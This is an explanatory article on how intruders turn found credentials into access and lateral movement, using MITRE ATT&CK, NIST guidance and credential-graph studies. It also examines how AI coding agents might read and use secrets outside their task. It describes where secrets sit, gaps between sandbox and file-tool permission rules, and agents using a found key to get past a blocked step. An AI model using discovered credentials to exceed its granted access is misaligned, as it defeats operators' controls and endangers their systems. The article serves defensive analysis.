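# Discovered Credentials and Lateral Movement: How Intruders Turn Found Secrets into Access, and What This Predicts about AI Agents

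## Credentials, access rights and lateral movement

Intruders who break into one computer often want something on another. They can attack the second computer's software, or they can search the first for a password or key that the second will accept. This search doesn't require a flaw in any program. The intruder finds a secret that somebody has left within reach, perhaps in a configuration file or the memory of a running program, and logs in with it much as its owner would.

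A credential is anything a system accepts as proof of identity, including passwords, keys, tokens and tickets. A discovered credential is one that someone finds while looking through a system and that nobody gave them for their task. The finder may be a criminal, a penetration tester hired by the owner to break in, or an AI agent, which is a language model that acts through tools such as a file reader or a command line. These agents now routinely read other people's files.

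### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that party may do. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for one common kind of token, specifies a separate error for a failure of each. One error means that the token has expired or its issuer has revoked it, so it is no longer good evidence of identity. The other means that the server accepts the token, but the request needs higher privileges than the token carries.

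Under NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards institute's rules for logging in over a network, a person authenticates by proving possession and control of an authenticator tied to the account. The server checks this proof but cannot see who supplied it. If the proof is a string of characters, anyone else who has a copy can pass the same check and receive the same rights. NIST acknowledges a similar limit with sharing, in that very few technical controls can detect when owners willingly hand over their secrets.

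Real intrusions match this expectation. MITRE, an American not-for-profit organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that intruders have reportedly used. One entry, MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2017), covers logins that use an account's real credentials. It records that the espionage group Suckfly extracted credentials from its victim's systems and then moved around the internal network as though it were the account owner.

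Systems can also check the circumstances of a login. MITRE suggests watching for odd hours and improbable locations, and NIST also allows such signals, though not as a replacement for an authentication factor. These checks should catch a thief on another continent, but they seem much weaker against someone who uses a found credential from the owner's own computer during the owner's working day. Coding agents usually run under those conditions.

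### When a copy is enough

The most important property of a credential for theft is whether someone can log in with only a copy of it.

| Credential | What it is | Is a copy enough to log in? |
|---|---|---|
| Password | A secret that a person remembers or a program stores | Yes, where the service asks for nothing more |
| Password hash | A scrambled form of a password, hard to work back from | On some Windows networks, yes; elsewhere the finder must usually guess the password first |
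| Private key | The secret half of a key pair, which signs a challenge from the server | Yes, if it sits in an unencrypted file |
| Bearer token | A string that grants access to whoever presents it | Yes, until it expires or the issuer revokes it |
| Kerberos ticket | A time-limited pass that a Windows network issues after login | Yes, until it expires, given the session key stored with it |
| Signing key | A key that lets its holder create new tokens that a system will accept | Not directly; the holder first makes a token, potentially for any account the issuer covers |

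A password alone satisfies the lowest of NIST's three levels of assurance. The middle level requires two distinct factors, so a found password is not enough there. Many real systems require less. FIN10, an extortion group in the ATT&CK catalogue, used stolen credentials to enter victims' networks through remote-access gateways that required a single factor.

Services store passwords as hashes so that a thief who copies the user list does not get the passwords. This often works, because the thief must still try guesses until one produces the right hash. The espionage group Salt Typhoon found hashed passwords in the configuration files of Cisco network equipment, cracked the weak ones and logged in. On Windows networks that still run an older login protocol called NTLM, an intruder can log in with a stolen hash without cracking it. The server sends a challenge, and the user's machine responds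 with a value computed from the hash. Because the exchange never uses the password itself, a copied hash works until the owner changes the password. Security people call this technique passing the hash.

A private key never crosses the network. The server sends a challenge, the holder signs it, and the server checks the signature against the matching public key. This protects against eavesdroppers but not against someone who copies the key file. NIST's highest level therefore requires a private key that cannot leave the hardware holding it, and rules out keys that synchronise between a person's devices, because synchronising a key means exporting it.

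The system creates tokens and tickets after a successful login and keeps them in memory or on disk so that the user does not have to type a password for every request. MITRE's *Use Alternate Authentication Material* (2020) describes how someone who steals one can skip both the password and the second factor. Jones and Hardt define a bearer token as one that any holder can use in any way that any other holder can, without proving possession of a key. The token's lifetime (an hour in Jones and Hardt's sample response) and scope limit the damage a thief can do. Engineers can also bind a token to a secret or a particular device, in which case it is no longer a bearer token and a copy found without that secret or device may be worthless.

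In Kerberos, the standard login protocol on Windows networks, an intruder's access depends heavily on which ticket they find. A service ticket gives access to one resource, while a ticket-granting ticket lets its holder request service tickets for everything the user may reach. The password hash of an account named KRBTGT gives wider access still, because it works much like a signing key. According to MITRE, a person with that hash can make ticket-granting tickets for any account in the domain, the group of machines and users that the network administers together. To shut that person out, administrators have to reset the KRBTGT password twice, because the domain still accepts tickets made under the previous password. Changing one user's password is not enough.

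APT29, a group that the US government attributes to Russian foreign intelligence, had the same power in the cloud during the SolarWinds intrusion, which came to light in 2020. The group forged SAML tokens, which are signed statements that a user has already logged in. Cloud services accepted the forgeries, so the group could impersonate users without providing a second authentication factor.

### From a foothold to the rest of the network

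The first machine or account that an intruder controls is the foothold, and moving from there to another is lateral movement. MITRE notes that intruders who do this with legitimate credentials and the operating system's own tools may be harder to spot than those who install their own software. Lateral movement can also cross from one organisation to another. For example, the group menuPass moved between IT service providers and their clients using accounts the two shared.

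Privilege escalation means gaining more rights than the account an intruder started with. MITRE's *Privilege Escalation* counts misconfigurations among the common ways of doing this, and its examples of elevated access range from full control of a machine to a user account that can reach one specific system. An intruder with an ordinary account who finds a database administrator's password in a badly protected file, and uses it, has therefore escalated privileges without exploiting a software bug. If the database runs on another machine, the same login is also lateral movement. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electric power companies, the Sandworm Team used valid accounts on the corporate network to escalate privileges, move laterally and keep its access.

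A service account belongs to a program, which cannot approve a login by phone as a person can. Its secret usually has to be stored where the program can read it unaided, and anything else running with the same rights can generally read it too. Service accounts can also have broad access. A group that ATT&CK lists as TeamPCP compromised credentials associated with open-source security scanners and pushed malicious code to every resource the scanners had access to. The standard precaution is least privilege, which means giving each account only the rights its work needs. This limits what an intruder can access with a credential but does not prevent the intruder from finding it.

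ATT&CK classifies this behaviour at several levels. A tactic is the intruder's goal, a technique is a way of achieving it, and a sub-technique is a more specific form of that technique. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of credential access as a tactic, dumping credentials from the operating system as a technique, and taking them from a protected Windows store called LSA Secrets as a sub-technique. A procedure example records a real case in which a named group, program or campaign used a technique or sub-technique. MITRE works mainly from public incident reports and says it can cover only a limited number of them, so procedure examples are good evidence that something has happened but don't reliably show how often. Two of the entries under *Valid Accounts* already concern campaigns in which intruders used AI systems for part of the work.

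### How an agent comes to read a secret

A language model relies on an ordinary program to open files. The model writes a request, and the program carries it out and adds the file's contents to the text the model reads next. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST, describes this as a loop that may run many times in one task, with the agent fetching more material based on its instructions and what it has found. The agent can therefore open files that nobody chose in advance.

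The surrounding program runs under somebody's account, and the operating system applies that account's rights to each file. By default, the agent can therefore read whatever the account can read, including secrets unrelated to the task. Developers can narrow this access, as Anthropic does in its coding agent, Claude Code. In Claude Code's manual mode, as documented by Anthropic in November 2026, the agent starts with read-only permissions and runs a built-in set of listing and reading commands without asking. Its file tools need the user's approval before they touch anything outside the folder where the session began. However, a command that the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. Most interactive sessions now start in a different mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those it classifies as unsafe.

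A sandbox is stricter because the operating system enforces its limits. Even so, under the defaults in Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, as of May 2026, a sandboxed command could write only inside the working folder but could read the entire computer except for certain denied directories. The sandbox also covers only commands. The University of Vermont notes in its August 2026 guidance for users that the agent's built-in file reader follows a separate set of permission rules, so an administrator who blocks a directory in one place has not necessarily blocked it in the other.

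The textbook answer would be to give the agent its own account with few rights. Booth and colleagues want access systems to be able to distinguish agents from people. They also ask the public how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict, at deployment, which actions it will need to take. NIST was still asking this in February 2026, which suggests that the field had no settled answer.

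### What has to be true for reading to become power

Suppose an operator lets an agent read files but not change anything, and one of the files contains the password to a database account that can delete records. The read-only rule may hold perfectly on the agent's own machine, but the database server runs elsewhere and checks only the password. If the agent can reach that server, being able to read the file also enables it to delete records. The question is how far this happens with capable agents in practice, and three separate conditions must hold before it does.

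The secret must be readable, which depends on the account's rights, what the sandbox and permission rules deny, and where the secret is stored. A plain file in a home directory is usually easy to read, while reading the memory of another user's program generally requires administrator rights.

The agent must be able to use the secret. A copy must be enough to log in, the credential must still be valid, and the account behind it must have useful rights. The agent also needs a tool that can present the credential and a network path to the system that accepts it. An agent in a sandbox with no network access may read a private key for a remote server but have no way to log in with it. An agent can also benefit from a credential it cannot read. In the cloud sessions that Anthropic hosts, the user's credential for GitHub, the code-hosting service, never enters the agent's virtual machine. A proxy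 outside the machine attaches it to the agent's requests.

The agent must also use the key it finds. It may fail to recognise the string as a key, or it may recognise the key and leave it alone. It may also treat the key as a way around an obstacle in its task. An approval prompt or a reviewing model may also stop the agent at this point.

All three conditions must hold for the same credential, so a defender can neutralize a credential by breaking any one of them. But an agent may come across hundreds of credentials while it works, and it needs only one that meets all three.

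Most of the historical evidence concerns the first two conditions. When a human intruder logs in with a password from a configuration file, the case shows that the password was readable and that it worked, but the intruder already intended to use whatever he found. In experiments where researchers tell an agent to attack a test network, the intent comes from the instructions. Neither kind of evidence can establish what an agent will do with a key it happens to find while fixing a bug, which has to be learned from agents that nobody told to break in.

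## What the ATT&CK catalogue records about where secrets are found

MITRE groups techniques for finding credentials by where the credentials are stored, so its catalogue roughly shows where people leave secrets and which accounts can read them. The main entry, MITRE ATT&CK's *Unsecured Credentials* (2020), covers secrets that people stored insecurely or misplaced. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre that MITRE runs, lists eight sub-techniques under it: files, shell history, the Windows registry, private keys, Group Policy Preferences, cloud metadata services, container interfaces and chat messages. A separate technique, OS Credential Dumping, covers secrets that the operating system holds for its own use. Another, Credentials from Password Stores, covers browsers and password managers.

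An ordinary user can read most unsecured credentials, but reading the operating system's own secrets nearly always requires administrator rights. Much of what an AI agent could read therefore depends on the rights of the account it runs under.

### Files, command histories and keys

A program that connects to a database unattended needs a stored password, and the simplest place to keep it is a configuration file beside the program. People also keep lists of their own passwords, teams keep shared lists on a network drive, and developers write passwords into source code, which carries them into the finished program. MITRE ATT&CK counts all of these as credentials in files, along with passwords in backups, saved virtual machines and container logs. A container log can include a password that somebody supplied as a setting when deploying the software. Any account with permission to open the file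 can read the secret. For a file in someone's home folder, that usually means the owner, every program running as the owner, and administrators.

What a secret gives access to depends on which person or program needed it. FIN13, a criminal group known for its attacks in Mexico, obtained administrative credentials by browsing local files on a machine it had compromised. Some configuration files contain keys that are more valuable to an intruder than a password. In the 2025 ToolShell attacks on Microsoft SharePoint servers, the intruders read two of the web server's configuration files and took the keys it uses to protect its tokens. They could then forge tokens that the server would accept as genuine. Changing users' passwords doesn't stop this, because the server checks the tokens against its key and doesn't require a password.

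Command histories are a less obvious place to look. A shell, the program that reads typed commands, records them so that users can repeat one without retyping it. According to MITRE ATT&CK, shells on Linux and macOS write this record to a file in the user's home folder at logout, typically keeping the last 1,000 commands. PowerShell, the newer Windows shell, also saves its history to a file, but the older Command Prompt keeps nothing after the session ends. Users often include a username and password in the command that starts a program, and the shell saves both. The same command may well include the server's name, so an intruder who reads it also learns where the password works.

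Users can read their own shell history without special rights. In the recorded case, Kinsing, malware that attacks container systems, searched shell histories for credentials. According to other ATT&CK entries, it also looked for private keys and logged in to remote hosts over SSH, the standard protocol for getting a command line on another machine.

SSH is also the main reason that private keys are stored on disk. The program that logs in has to read the key, so the key is usually in a standard folder in the user's home directory. Anyone who copies it can use it to log in to servers that trust the matching public key. Rocke, a group that secretly mines cryptocurrency on other people's computers, used the SSH keys on an infected machine to spread its mining software through the network. If a key also requires a passphrase, an intruder may record the user's typing or guess the passphrase offline,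 where no server can lock them out, according to MITRE ATT&CK. The Linux malware Ebury intercepted both unencrypted keys and the passphrases for encrypted ones.

Some private keys are stored where ordinary users can't open them. APT29 took one from the server that issued its victim's login statements and used it to decrypt the certificates that sign them. That key was far better protected than a developer's SSH key and gave access to far more. The forged SAML tokens in the SolarWinds intrusion depended on this kind of theft.

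ATT&CK has no separate entry under Unsecured Credentials for environment variables, which are named settings that a program receives when it starts. They often hold API keys, the strings that programs use to log in to online services. ATT&CK lists thefts from environment variables under credentials in files. One example is Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through shared JavaScript packages and collected credentials and API keys from the environment of the program that ran it. ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, mentions environment variables in its version of the technique, which MITRE D3FEND's *Unsecured Credentials* reproduces.

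### The registry and Group Policy Preferences

The Windows registry is a central database of settings, and some programs save passwords there. Windows may also store one there for automatic logon, which lets a machine start and log in without anyone typing. MITRE ATT&CK distinguishes the part of the registry for the whole machine from the part for the current user. Ordinary users can generally read their own part and much of the machine's, but Windows blocks them from the sections that hold its own password databases.

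These passwords often give access to mailboxes and remote sessions. StrelaStealer, malware that steals email accounts, reads the server name, username and password that Outlook has saved for the current user. TrickBot, which began as malware for stealing bank logins, collected credentials from the saved sessions of PuTTY, a popular SSH program for Windows. MITRE advises against storing credentials in the registry. If software requires it, MITRE suggests giving the associated account few rights.

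Group Policy Preferences show how encryption can fail to protect a secret. They let administrators set up local accounts on many Windows machines from one central policy, and the policy file could include the account's encrypted password. Every machine has to fetch the policy, so the domain controller (the server that manages logins for the network) publishes it in a shared folder that any domain user can open. According to MITRE ATT&CK, anyone can then decrypt the password because the encryption key is public.

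If the policy set up a local administrator, an intruder with one ordinary account can therefore obtain administrator rights on every machine the policy covers. The criminal group Wizard Spider used ready-made tools to look for such passwords in a network it had compromised. Microsoft issued an update in 2014 that stops administrators from storing new passwords this way. MITRE still tells administrators to search the shared folder and remove any that remain, so an old policy on a patched network can presumably still expose its password.

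### Cloud services, containers and chat

A virtual machine in the cloud often needs to call other cloud services, such as file storage. For this, Amazon provides a metadata service, which the machine can query over the network for information about itself and for temporary credentials. Amazon says customers therefore no longer need to write lasting secrets into their machines, in a passage quoted in risk3sixty's *how to use aws metadata service*. The service removes that kind of discovered credential but introduces another, because anyone who can access the machine can also access the service, according to MITRE ATT&CK. ATT&CK adds that the service's responses may include startup scripts containing further secrets.

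File permissions don't protect this credential because it isn't stored in a file. It gives access to whatever cloud resources the owner has allowed that machine to use. TeamTNT, another group that mines cryptocurrency on hijacked computers, used machines it controlled to query Amazon's service for credentials. Intruders can sometimes get the same information from outside by exploiting a public web server to make the request for them.

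Kubernetes is a widely used system for managing containers, which are packages that each run a program separately from others on the same machine. It can store passwords and keys centrally and pass them to the containers that need them. According to MITRE ATT&CK, someone inside a container can request those secrets if the container's service account has sufficient permissions. That person's rights on the machine matter less than the permissions an administrator gave the service account, perhaps without expecting anybody to use them by hand. MITRE's example is Peirates, a tool for testing Kubernetes security that can request secrets this way. These secrets may give access to a database, another container or the cluster's management functions. Intruders can also look for service account tokens in files on disk, as the malware Hildegard did.

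People also send each other passwords. In March 2023 MITRE ATT&CK added an entry for credentials in email, chat services such as Slack and Teams, and project tools such as Jira. Every member of a channel can usually read passwords pasted into it, and so can an automated tool that the company has connected to the service. LAPSUS$, an extortion group, searched several of these systems for credentials to help it escalate privileges and move laterally. Another group, NIMBUS MANTICORE, took credentials from internal ticketing systems, where employees report problems to the IT department and sometimes include a login.

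### Secrets that the operating system guards

After each login, a Windows program called LSASS keeps credentials in its process memory for later requests. These may include password hashes, tickets and sometimes plain passwords. MITRE ATT&CK states that reading them requires an administrator account or SYSTEM, the account Windows itself runs under.

Taking credentials from memory is useful to an intruder who already controls a machine because other people log in to it. If a network administrator has logged in to an employee's computer to fix a fault, credentials for a much more powerful account may still be in memory. Olympic Destroyer, the malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics, extracted credentials from LSASS and used them with Windows' own remote administration tools to spread to other machines. MITRE ATT&CK's *OS Credential Dumping* (2017) says that taking passwords from memory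 on Linux requires root, the equivalent of an administrator.

Windows also stores credentials on disk. The Security Account Manager database holds password hashes for the machine's local accounts, and LSA Secrets can contain the passwords of service accounts. According to MITRE ATT&CK, reading either one requires SYSTEM access. Windows keeps service account passwords in recoverable form because it has to start the services when nobody is there to enter them. Agrius, a group that has attacked Israeli universities and technology companies, copied the Security Account Manager database from its victims' machines.

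According to MITRE ATT&CK, Linux keeps its password hashes in a file that only root can read by default. On a Windows network, the most valuable target is the domain controller's database, which contains the hashes for the whole domain. Intruders need high privileges on that server to copy the live database, but MITRE ATT&CK notes that they may also search for backups of it. A backup on a carelessly shared drive can expose the same hashes to intruders who lack those privileges.

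Password stores fall between these guarded databases and ordinary files. A browser encrypts the passwords it saves but must decrypt them to fill in a login form. Since the browser runs as the user, the user must have access to much of what it needs to decrypt them. Volt Typhoon, a group that the US government attributes to China, accessed the file in which Chrome keeps the key for its saved passwords. Vidar, a commercially sold password stealer, decrypted Firefox's store on the victim's machine. A text reader that opens the encrypted file gets only unreadable data. It also needs the key, which Windows may tie to the user's login, so that a program must run under the user's account to recover it. A password manager with a master password is even harder to read while it is locked.

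The table separates the rights that each place requires from the kind of tool that can reach it.

| Place | Rights the reader needs | Is a plain file reader enough? | What the secret usually opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration files, scripts and source code | Ordinary account with permission to open the file | Yes | Databases, online services and other accounts |
| Shell history | Ordinary account, for its own history | Yes | Servers and databases that the user works with |
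| Private key files | Ordinary account, for its own keys | Yes, unless the key has a passphrase | Servers that trust the key |
| Group Policy Preferences | Any domain account | Yes for the file; the reader must then decrypt the password | Local accounts on many Windows machines |
| Registry settings | Ordinary account, for its own settings and many of the machine's | No, the reader needs a command or program | Mailboxes, remote sessions and automatic logons |
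| Browser password stores | Ordinary account, for its own store | Rarely, because of the encryption | Websites and email |
| Cloud metadata service | Any account on the virtual machine, unless the owner restricts it | No, the reader must make a network request | Cloud resources that the machine may use |
| Chat and ticketing systems | Membership of the channel or project | No, the reader needs a connection to the service | Anything that colleagues have shared |
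| Kubernetes secrets | A service account with sufficient permissions | No, the reader must make a network request | Databases, containers and the cluster itself |
| LSASS process memory | Administrator or SYSTEM | No | Accounts of people who have logged in |
| Windows local account database and LSA Secrets | SYSTEM | No | Local accounts and service accounts |
| Linux password hashes | Root | Yes, but only as root | Local accounts, once the reader guesses the password |
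| Domain controller's database | High privileges on that server | No, but a backup may be an ordinary file | Every account in the domain |

### From finding a credential to using it

ATT&CK records finding a secret and using it as separate techniques. Logging in with a found password counts as Valid Accounts (T1078). If the login reaches another machine through SSH, remote desktop or Windows file sharing, it also counts as Remote Services (T1021). Hashes, tickets and tokens have their own technique, Use Alternate Authentication Material (T1550), because the intruder never presents a password. Its sub-technique for application tokens, which Glexia reproduces, covers tokens for cloud systems, containers and online software.

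The cases under MITRE's Valid Accounts give some idea of how directly intruders go from finding credentials to using them. FIN6, a group that steals payment card data, collected usernames and password hashes from various systems and used stolen credentials to move laterally. Lazarus Group, which the US government attributes to North Korea, used administrator credentials to enter restricted parts of a network. The malware Dtrack had credentials written into its code and used them to open a network share, which suggests that someone had found them earlier. VOID MANTICORE tested whether its stolen credentials worked before doing anything harmful with them, which seems sensible for an intruder who doesn't know how old a password is.

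When pngdowner, an older piece of malware, fails its first attempt to reach the internet, it tries to extract saved proxy credentials from Windows and then uses them for its later requests. Its developers programmed this response in advance, so it isn't evidence of whether an AI agent would improvise one. It does show that finding credentials and using them to get around a blocked connection takes very little sophistication.

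MITRE also warns about overlapping permissions. When one person or password has access to local machines, the Windows domain and the cloud, an intruder can move from one account to the next until they reach a domain administrator's account. The catalogue doesn't record these routes, though. It may list a group under files, Valid Accounts and Remote Services without recording which file held the password or which machine that password opened. A reader has to find those details in the incident report behind each entry.

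### Why a hash can stand in for a password

Whether a thief can pass a stolen hash or must crack it first depends on what the server requires at login. On a typical website, the user sends the password *p*, and the server computes its hash H(*p*) and accepts the login if the result equals the stored value *h*. A thief can't log in by sending *h*, because the server would hash it again and get a different value, so the thief has to find *p* by guessing.

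In NTLM, by contrast, the server sends a random challenge *c*. The user's machine computes *h* = H(*p*) from the password and then a response *r* = F(*h*, *c*), where F is a function that mixes the hash with the challenge. The system that checks the login already stores *h*, so it computes the same response and compares the two. Because the password affects the response only through *h*, anyone who has *h* can compute the correct response to any future challenge without knowing the password.

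Microsoft had a good reason to use this kind of design. The password never crosses the network, so an eavesdropper can't read it, and a recorded response won't work for the next challenge. However, the stored hash becomes as sensitive as the password. Kerberos has a related weakness, because someone who steals a user's long-term key, which is also derived from the password, can request tickets with it.

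Windows also computes these hashes without a salt, a random value that many other systems mix in so that equal passwords produce different hashes. If a company gives the local administrator the same password on every computer, the hash is also the same, and an intruder who copies it from one computer may be able to access them all. MITRE therefore recommends a unique local administrator password for each system. It adds that putting a domain account in the local administrator group on many machines is often equivalent to reusing one local administrator password across them.

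APT41, a Chinese group that mixes espionage with crime, took password hashes from memory and used them to authenticate to other accounts. On Linux, a stolen hash is usually less useful, because an SSH server that accepts passwords requires the password itself.

### What the number of examples can mean

The number of procedure examples in each ATT&CK entry is not a reliable basis for ranking the places where intruders find secrets. The entry for LSASS memory lists 79 examples, private keys 23, the registry ten and Group Policy Preferences five. The entry for files listed 44 in December 2026. The entry for shell history listed only one, Kinsing, in July 2026, but that doesn't show that intruders rarely search shell histories.

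Each group, program or campaign counts once in an entry, however many victims it had. Salt Typhoon, for example, appears once under files, regardless of how many networks it read configuration files on. Of the 44 examples under files, 25 are software, 16 are groups and three are campaigns. Many of the software examples describe what a tool can do, so they aren't evidence of a particular theft. The registry entry, for instance, includes Reg, a standard Windows utility, because intruders may use it to search for passwords.

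The examples also overlap. Six of the 44 under files mention LaZagne, a free program that recovers saved passwords. One of these is for LaZagne itself, and the other five are for groups or software that use it. More than half of the examples under LSASS memory mention Mimikatz, a tool for extracting Windows credentials, or something built from it. The classification is also inconsistent. Kali365, a phishing kit that searches stolen mailboxes for API keys, is listed under files even though the entry for chat messages explicitly covers email. ShinyHunters is listed under files for gathering personal information from databases, although personal information is not a credential.

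Some thefts are also much easier to notice than others. Security software monitors for unfamiliar programs opening LSASS memory, a well-known warning sign. An intruder who reads a history file from the stolen account's own shell looks like the account's owner, and many organisations probably don't log individual file reads. An investigator may see that the intruder logged in to a second server but never learn where the password came from. If the intruder used a tool that copies a whole home folder, it would also take the shell history, but the investigator might report only that files were copied.

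Reports also take time to reach the catalogue, since MITRE updates it twice a year. SentinelLABS's *PCPJack* describes a toolkit, discovered on 28 April 2026, that harvests cloud credentials and spreads to further systems. According to Hive Pro's *PCPJack Hijacks Vulnerable Servers With Worm-Like Cloud Propagation Tactics*, the toolkit reads shell histories and SSH settings to identify further targets, then tries its harvested credentials across the systems it can reach. Ten weeks after the discovery, the shell history entry did not list it. PCPJack may not belong there, because Hive Pro describes it searching the histories for targets and doesn't mention passwords. Even so, intruders evidently find these files useful in more ways than a single example would suggest.

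The one example is therefore evidence that intruders do search shell histories. The difference between one and 79 may partly reflect intruders' preferences, but differences in detection and record-keeping could produce much of it.

MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) gives 178 groups in the part of the catalogue that covers company networks, as of October 2026. The LSASS entry lists 44 groups, about a quarter of that total, compared with about 9% for files. The catalogue includes only groups that attracted enough public attention to earn an entry, and a single report from any time is enough to put a group on a technique's list, so these shares don't measure the chance that the next intruder will try either technique. Companies nevertheless use the catalogue to measure their security, by counting how many techniques their security products cover. Virkud, Inam and colleagues say in *How does Endpoint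 Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* that it is unclear how suitable this coverage is as a measure of security.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides a better count because it starts from a defined population. It classifies the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Only 54 of them, or 6.5%, used Anthropic's models for lateral movement, and fewer than 12 used them for remote services such as SSH and remote desktop, while 69% used them to develop tools or other capabilities. The sample includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, so even these percentages describe a selected group of people who misused one company's models and were caught.

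The rare accounts that used a model for lateral movement were also riskier by Anthropic's own measure, with an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Remote Services, Valid Accounts and OS Credential Dumping were each three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts. This association probably arises partly because the score also reflects how much harm the investigators thought an account could do. The number of techniques predicted risk poorly. The highest-scoring operation used 30, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, and Guru and colleagues attribute its danger to the way an AI agent linked the steps together, which a list of techniques doesn't show.

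### What an agent with ordinary file access could read

For predicting which secrets an agent could read, the rights that each place requires are more useful than the number of past cases. An agent with a file reader, running under a developer's ordinary account with no denied folders, could read configuration files, source code, the developer's shell history and any private keys in the home folder. On a Windows network it could also open the shared policy folder. It would come across some of these secrets without searching for them, for example when opening a project's configuration file to fix a bug. Shell histories and SSH keys normally lie outside the project folder, so an approval prompt or a denied directory is more likely to keep the agent away from them.

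With a command line, the agent could reach considerably more. It could query the registry, and the commands it runs would usually inherit the developer's environment variables. On a cloud machine, it could request credentials from the metadata service if the sandbox allows the request. In a Kubernetes container, it could retrieve stored secrets if the service account has permission. The agent can read chat messages if someone connects it to the company's chat service, which people increasingly do so that it can look up past discussions.

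The same agent could not read LSASS memory, the Windows account databases, LSA Secrets or the Linux password hashes, or copy the domain controller's live database. These limits apply only if the agent runs under an ordinary account. Developers sometimes run agents as an administrator, and programs in containers often run as root. Root in a container can normally access only the container's own files, but these can include secrets that Kubernetes has placed there and any folders shared from the host machine.

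The agent may also get past the barrier using ordinary file access, if it finds an administrator's password in a forgotten script or an old group policy. That password could give it access to everything Windows protects on that machine.

Reading a file is easier than using the secrets in it. An intruder has to decrypt a browser's password store under the right account and crack a Linux hash, and can use a Windows hash only with software that can present it. A plain password in a configuration file needs none of this work. It is among the easiest credentials to find, and for an agent that mainly reads text, it is probably the most useful one on the machine.

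## Graph models of how one credential leads to another

ATT&CK leaves out the routes from one credential to the next machine. Researchers usually represent these routes as a graph, a set of points joined by links. The points in a credential graph are machines and accounts. A machine *stores* an account if someone who controls the machine can read a working credential there for that account. An account *opens* a machine if the account's credential is enough to log in to it. An intruder gets from one machine to the next by following a *stores* link and then an *opens* link.

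Each link runs one way. A laptop that stores a server's key gives an intruder access to the server, but an intruder who starts on the server gets no access to the laptop unless the server stores a credential for it.

Which credentials an intruder can read on a machine also depends on the rights of the account they are using. Most published models count only logins with administrator rights, so that they can assume the intruder reads everything on each machine. A model of an agent running under an ordinary account would need a separate node for each pair of machine and account.

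### Counting the machines within reach

Let *R*(0) be the set containing only the foothold. Each round then adds every machine that the credentials found so far will open:

*R*(*t* + 1) = *R*(*t*) together with every machine *y* such that some machine *x* in *R*(*t*) stores an account that opens *y*

The procedure stops when a round adds no machines, so every earlier round must add at least one. In a network of *n* machines, it therefore finds every reachable machine within *n* − 1 rounds, as Tyagi and Murugesan (2025) note in *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation*.

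Take an invented network of six machines, with the foothold on a developer's laptop.

| Machine | Account it stores | What that account opens | Round reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Developer (SSH key) | Build server, test database | Start |
| Build server | Deployment (password in a configuration file) | Test database, file server | 1 |
| Test database | None | Nothing | 1 |
| File server | Backup (password in a script) | Backup server | 2 |
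| Backup server | Developer (key in an old copy of the laptop's files) | Build server, test database | 3 |
| Payroll server | Deployment (password in a configuration file) | Test database, file server | Never |

The developer's key opens the build server and the test database in round 1. The database holds no credentials, but the build server holds the deployment password, which opens the file server in round 2. A script there contains the backup password, which opens the backup server in round 3. In round 4 the intruder finds only another copy of the developer's key, which opens nothing new, so the search ends with five of the six machines reached. The sixth, the payroll server, stays out of reach because no account in the table opens it. But an intruder who started on the payroll server would reach everything except the laptop.

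Some of these secrets matter much more than others. The intruder on the laptop still reaches five machines if an administrator deletes the old key from the backup server, but only three if the administrator removes the deployment password from the build server. An intruder who overlooks that password also reaches only three.

The procedure shows which routes exist but not how likely they are to work. Tyagi and Murugesan, who work for a security vendor, therefore give each link a probability of success. They multiply the probabilities along a route and combine alternative routes as if they were independent. Two routes that each work half the time would then give a 75% chance that at least one works. But if both depend on the same stolen password, they fail together when it stops working, and the chance is still 50%. Tyagi and Murugesan acknowledge this problem, which seems serious for a model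 of credential theft because reused credentials are often why there are several routes.

### Identity snowballs in a large organisation

*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009), a Microsoft Research paper, was the first to measure such a graph in a large organisation. It studied "identity snowball attacks", in which Kerberos works as designed throughout. An intruder who controls a computer that Alice has logged in to can use her ticket-granting ticket to take over every machine she administers, then look there for the tickets of anyone else who has logged in.

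The graph has points for machines, accounts and security groups, which are lists of accounts that share the same rights. A login links a machine to an account (the *stores* relation). Administrator rights link an account or a group to a machine (the *opens* relation), and a third kind of link records group membership. The data covered eight and a half days in March 2007 at one unnamed organisation, with 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 groups. Of the 4.5 million links, 3.7 million were group memberships and 130,796 were logins.

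The researchers picked 1,000 machines at random from those where somebody had logged in during the period. From 981 of them, an intruder could reach more than 1,000 other machines. The researchers withheld exact figures above 1,000 for confidentiality, so the typical reach may have been far larger.

This calculation ignores the time of each login, so a ticket that existed for an hour on Monday counts as available all week. Dunagan and colleagues defend this by arguing that people tend to log in to the same machines again. They also tried the opposite assumption, that every ticket disappears immediately after login and no login recurs after the period ends. From 100 random starting machines, the median intruder still reached over 700 machines within a day and over 1,000 within four days. This result counts against expiry as a defence, although the calculation in effect gives the intruder perfect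 timing, since he has to be ready on each captured machine when somebody logs in.

Heat-ray is software that looks for the links whose removal would break up the graph with the least effort. In each round it proposed 900 changes and learned from which ones a person accepted. After ten rounds and 1,745 accepted changes, 41 of 1,000 sampled machines could reach more than 1,000 others. The first round had cut the number from 981 to 453 with 78 changes. Much of the danger therefore came from a small number of decisions made for convenience, such as giving groups of thousands of people administrator rights on some machines, or having automated scripts log in to many machines with one powerful account.

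Simple rules did worse. Taking rights away from the groups with the most members and machines, and restricting the most powerful accounts to one machine each, still left more than 240 dangerous starting points out of 1,000. All of these reductions were calculated on the graph, and nobody tested them by attacking the network. In 2009 Dunagan and colleagues knew of no identity snowball attack inside a large enterprise, but the Olympic Destroyer malware later spread in much the same way.

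### BloodHound and the map of existing routes

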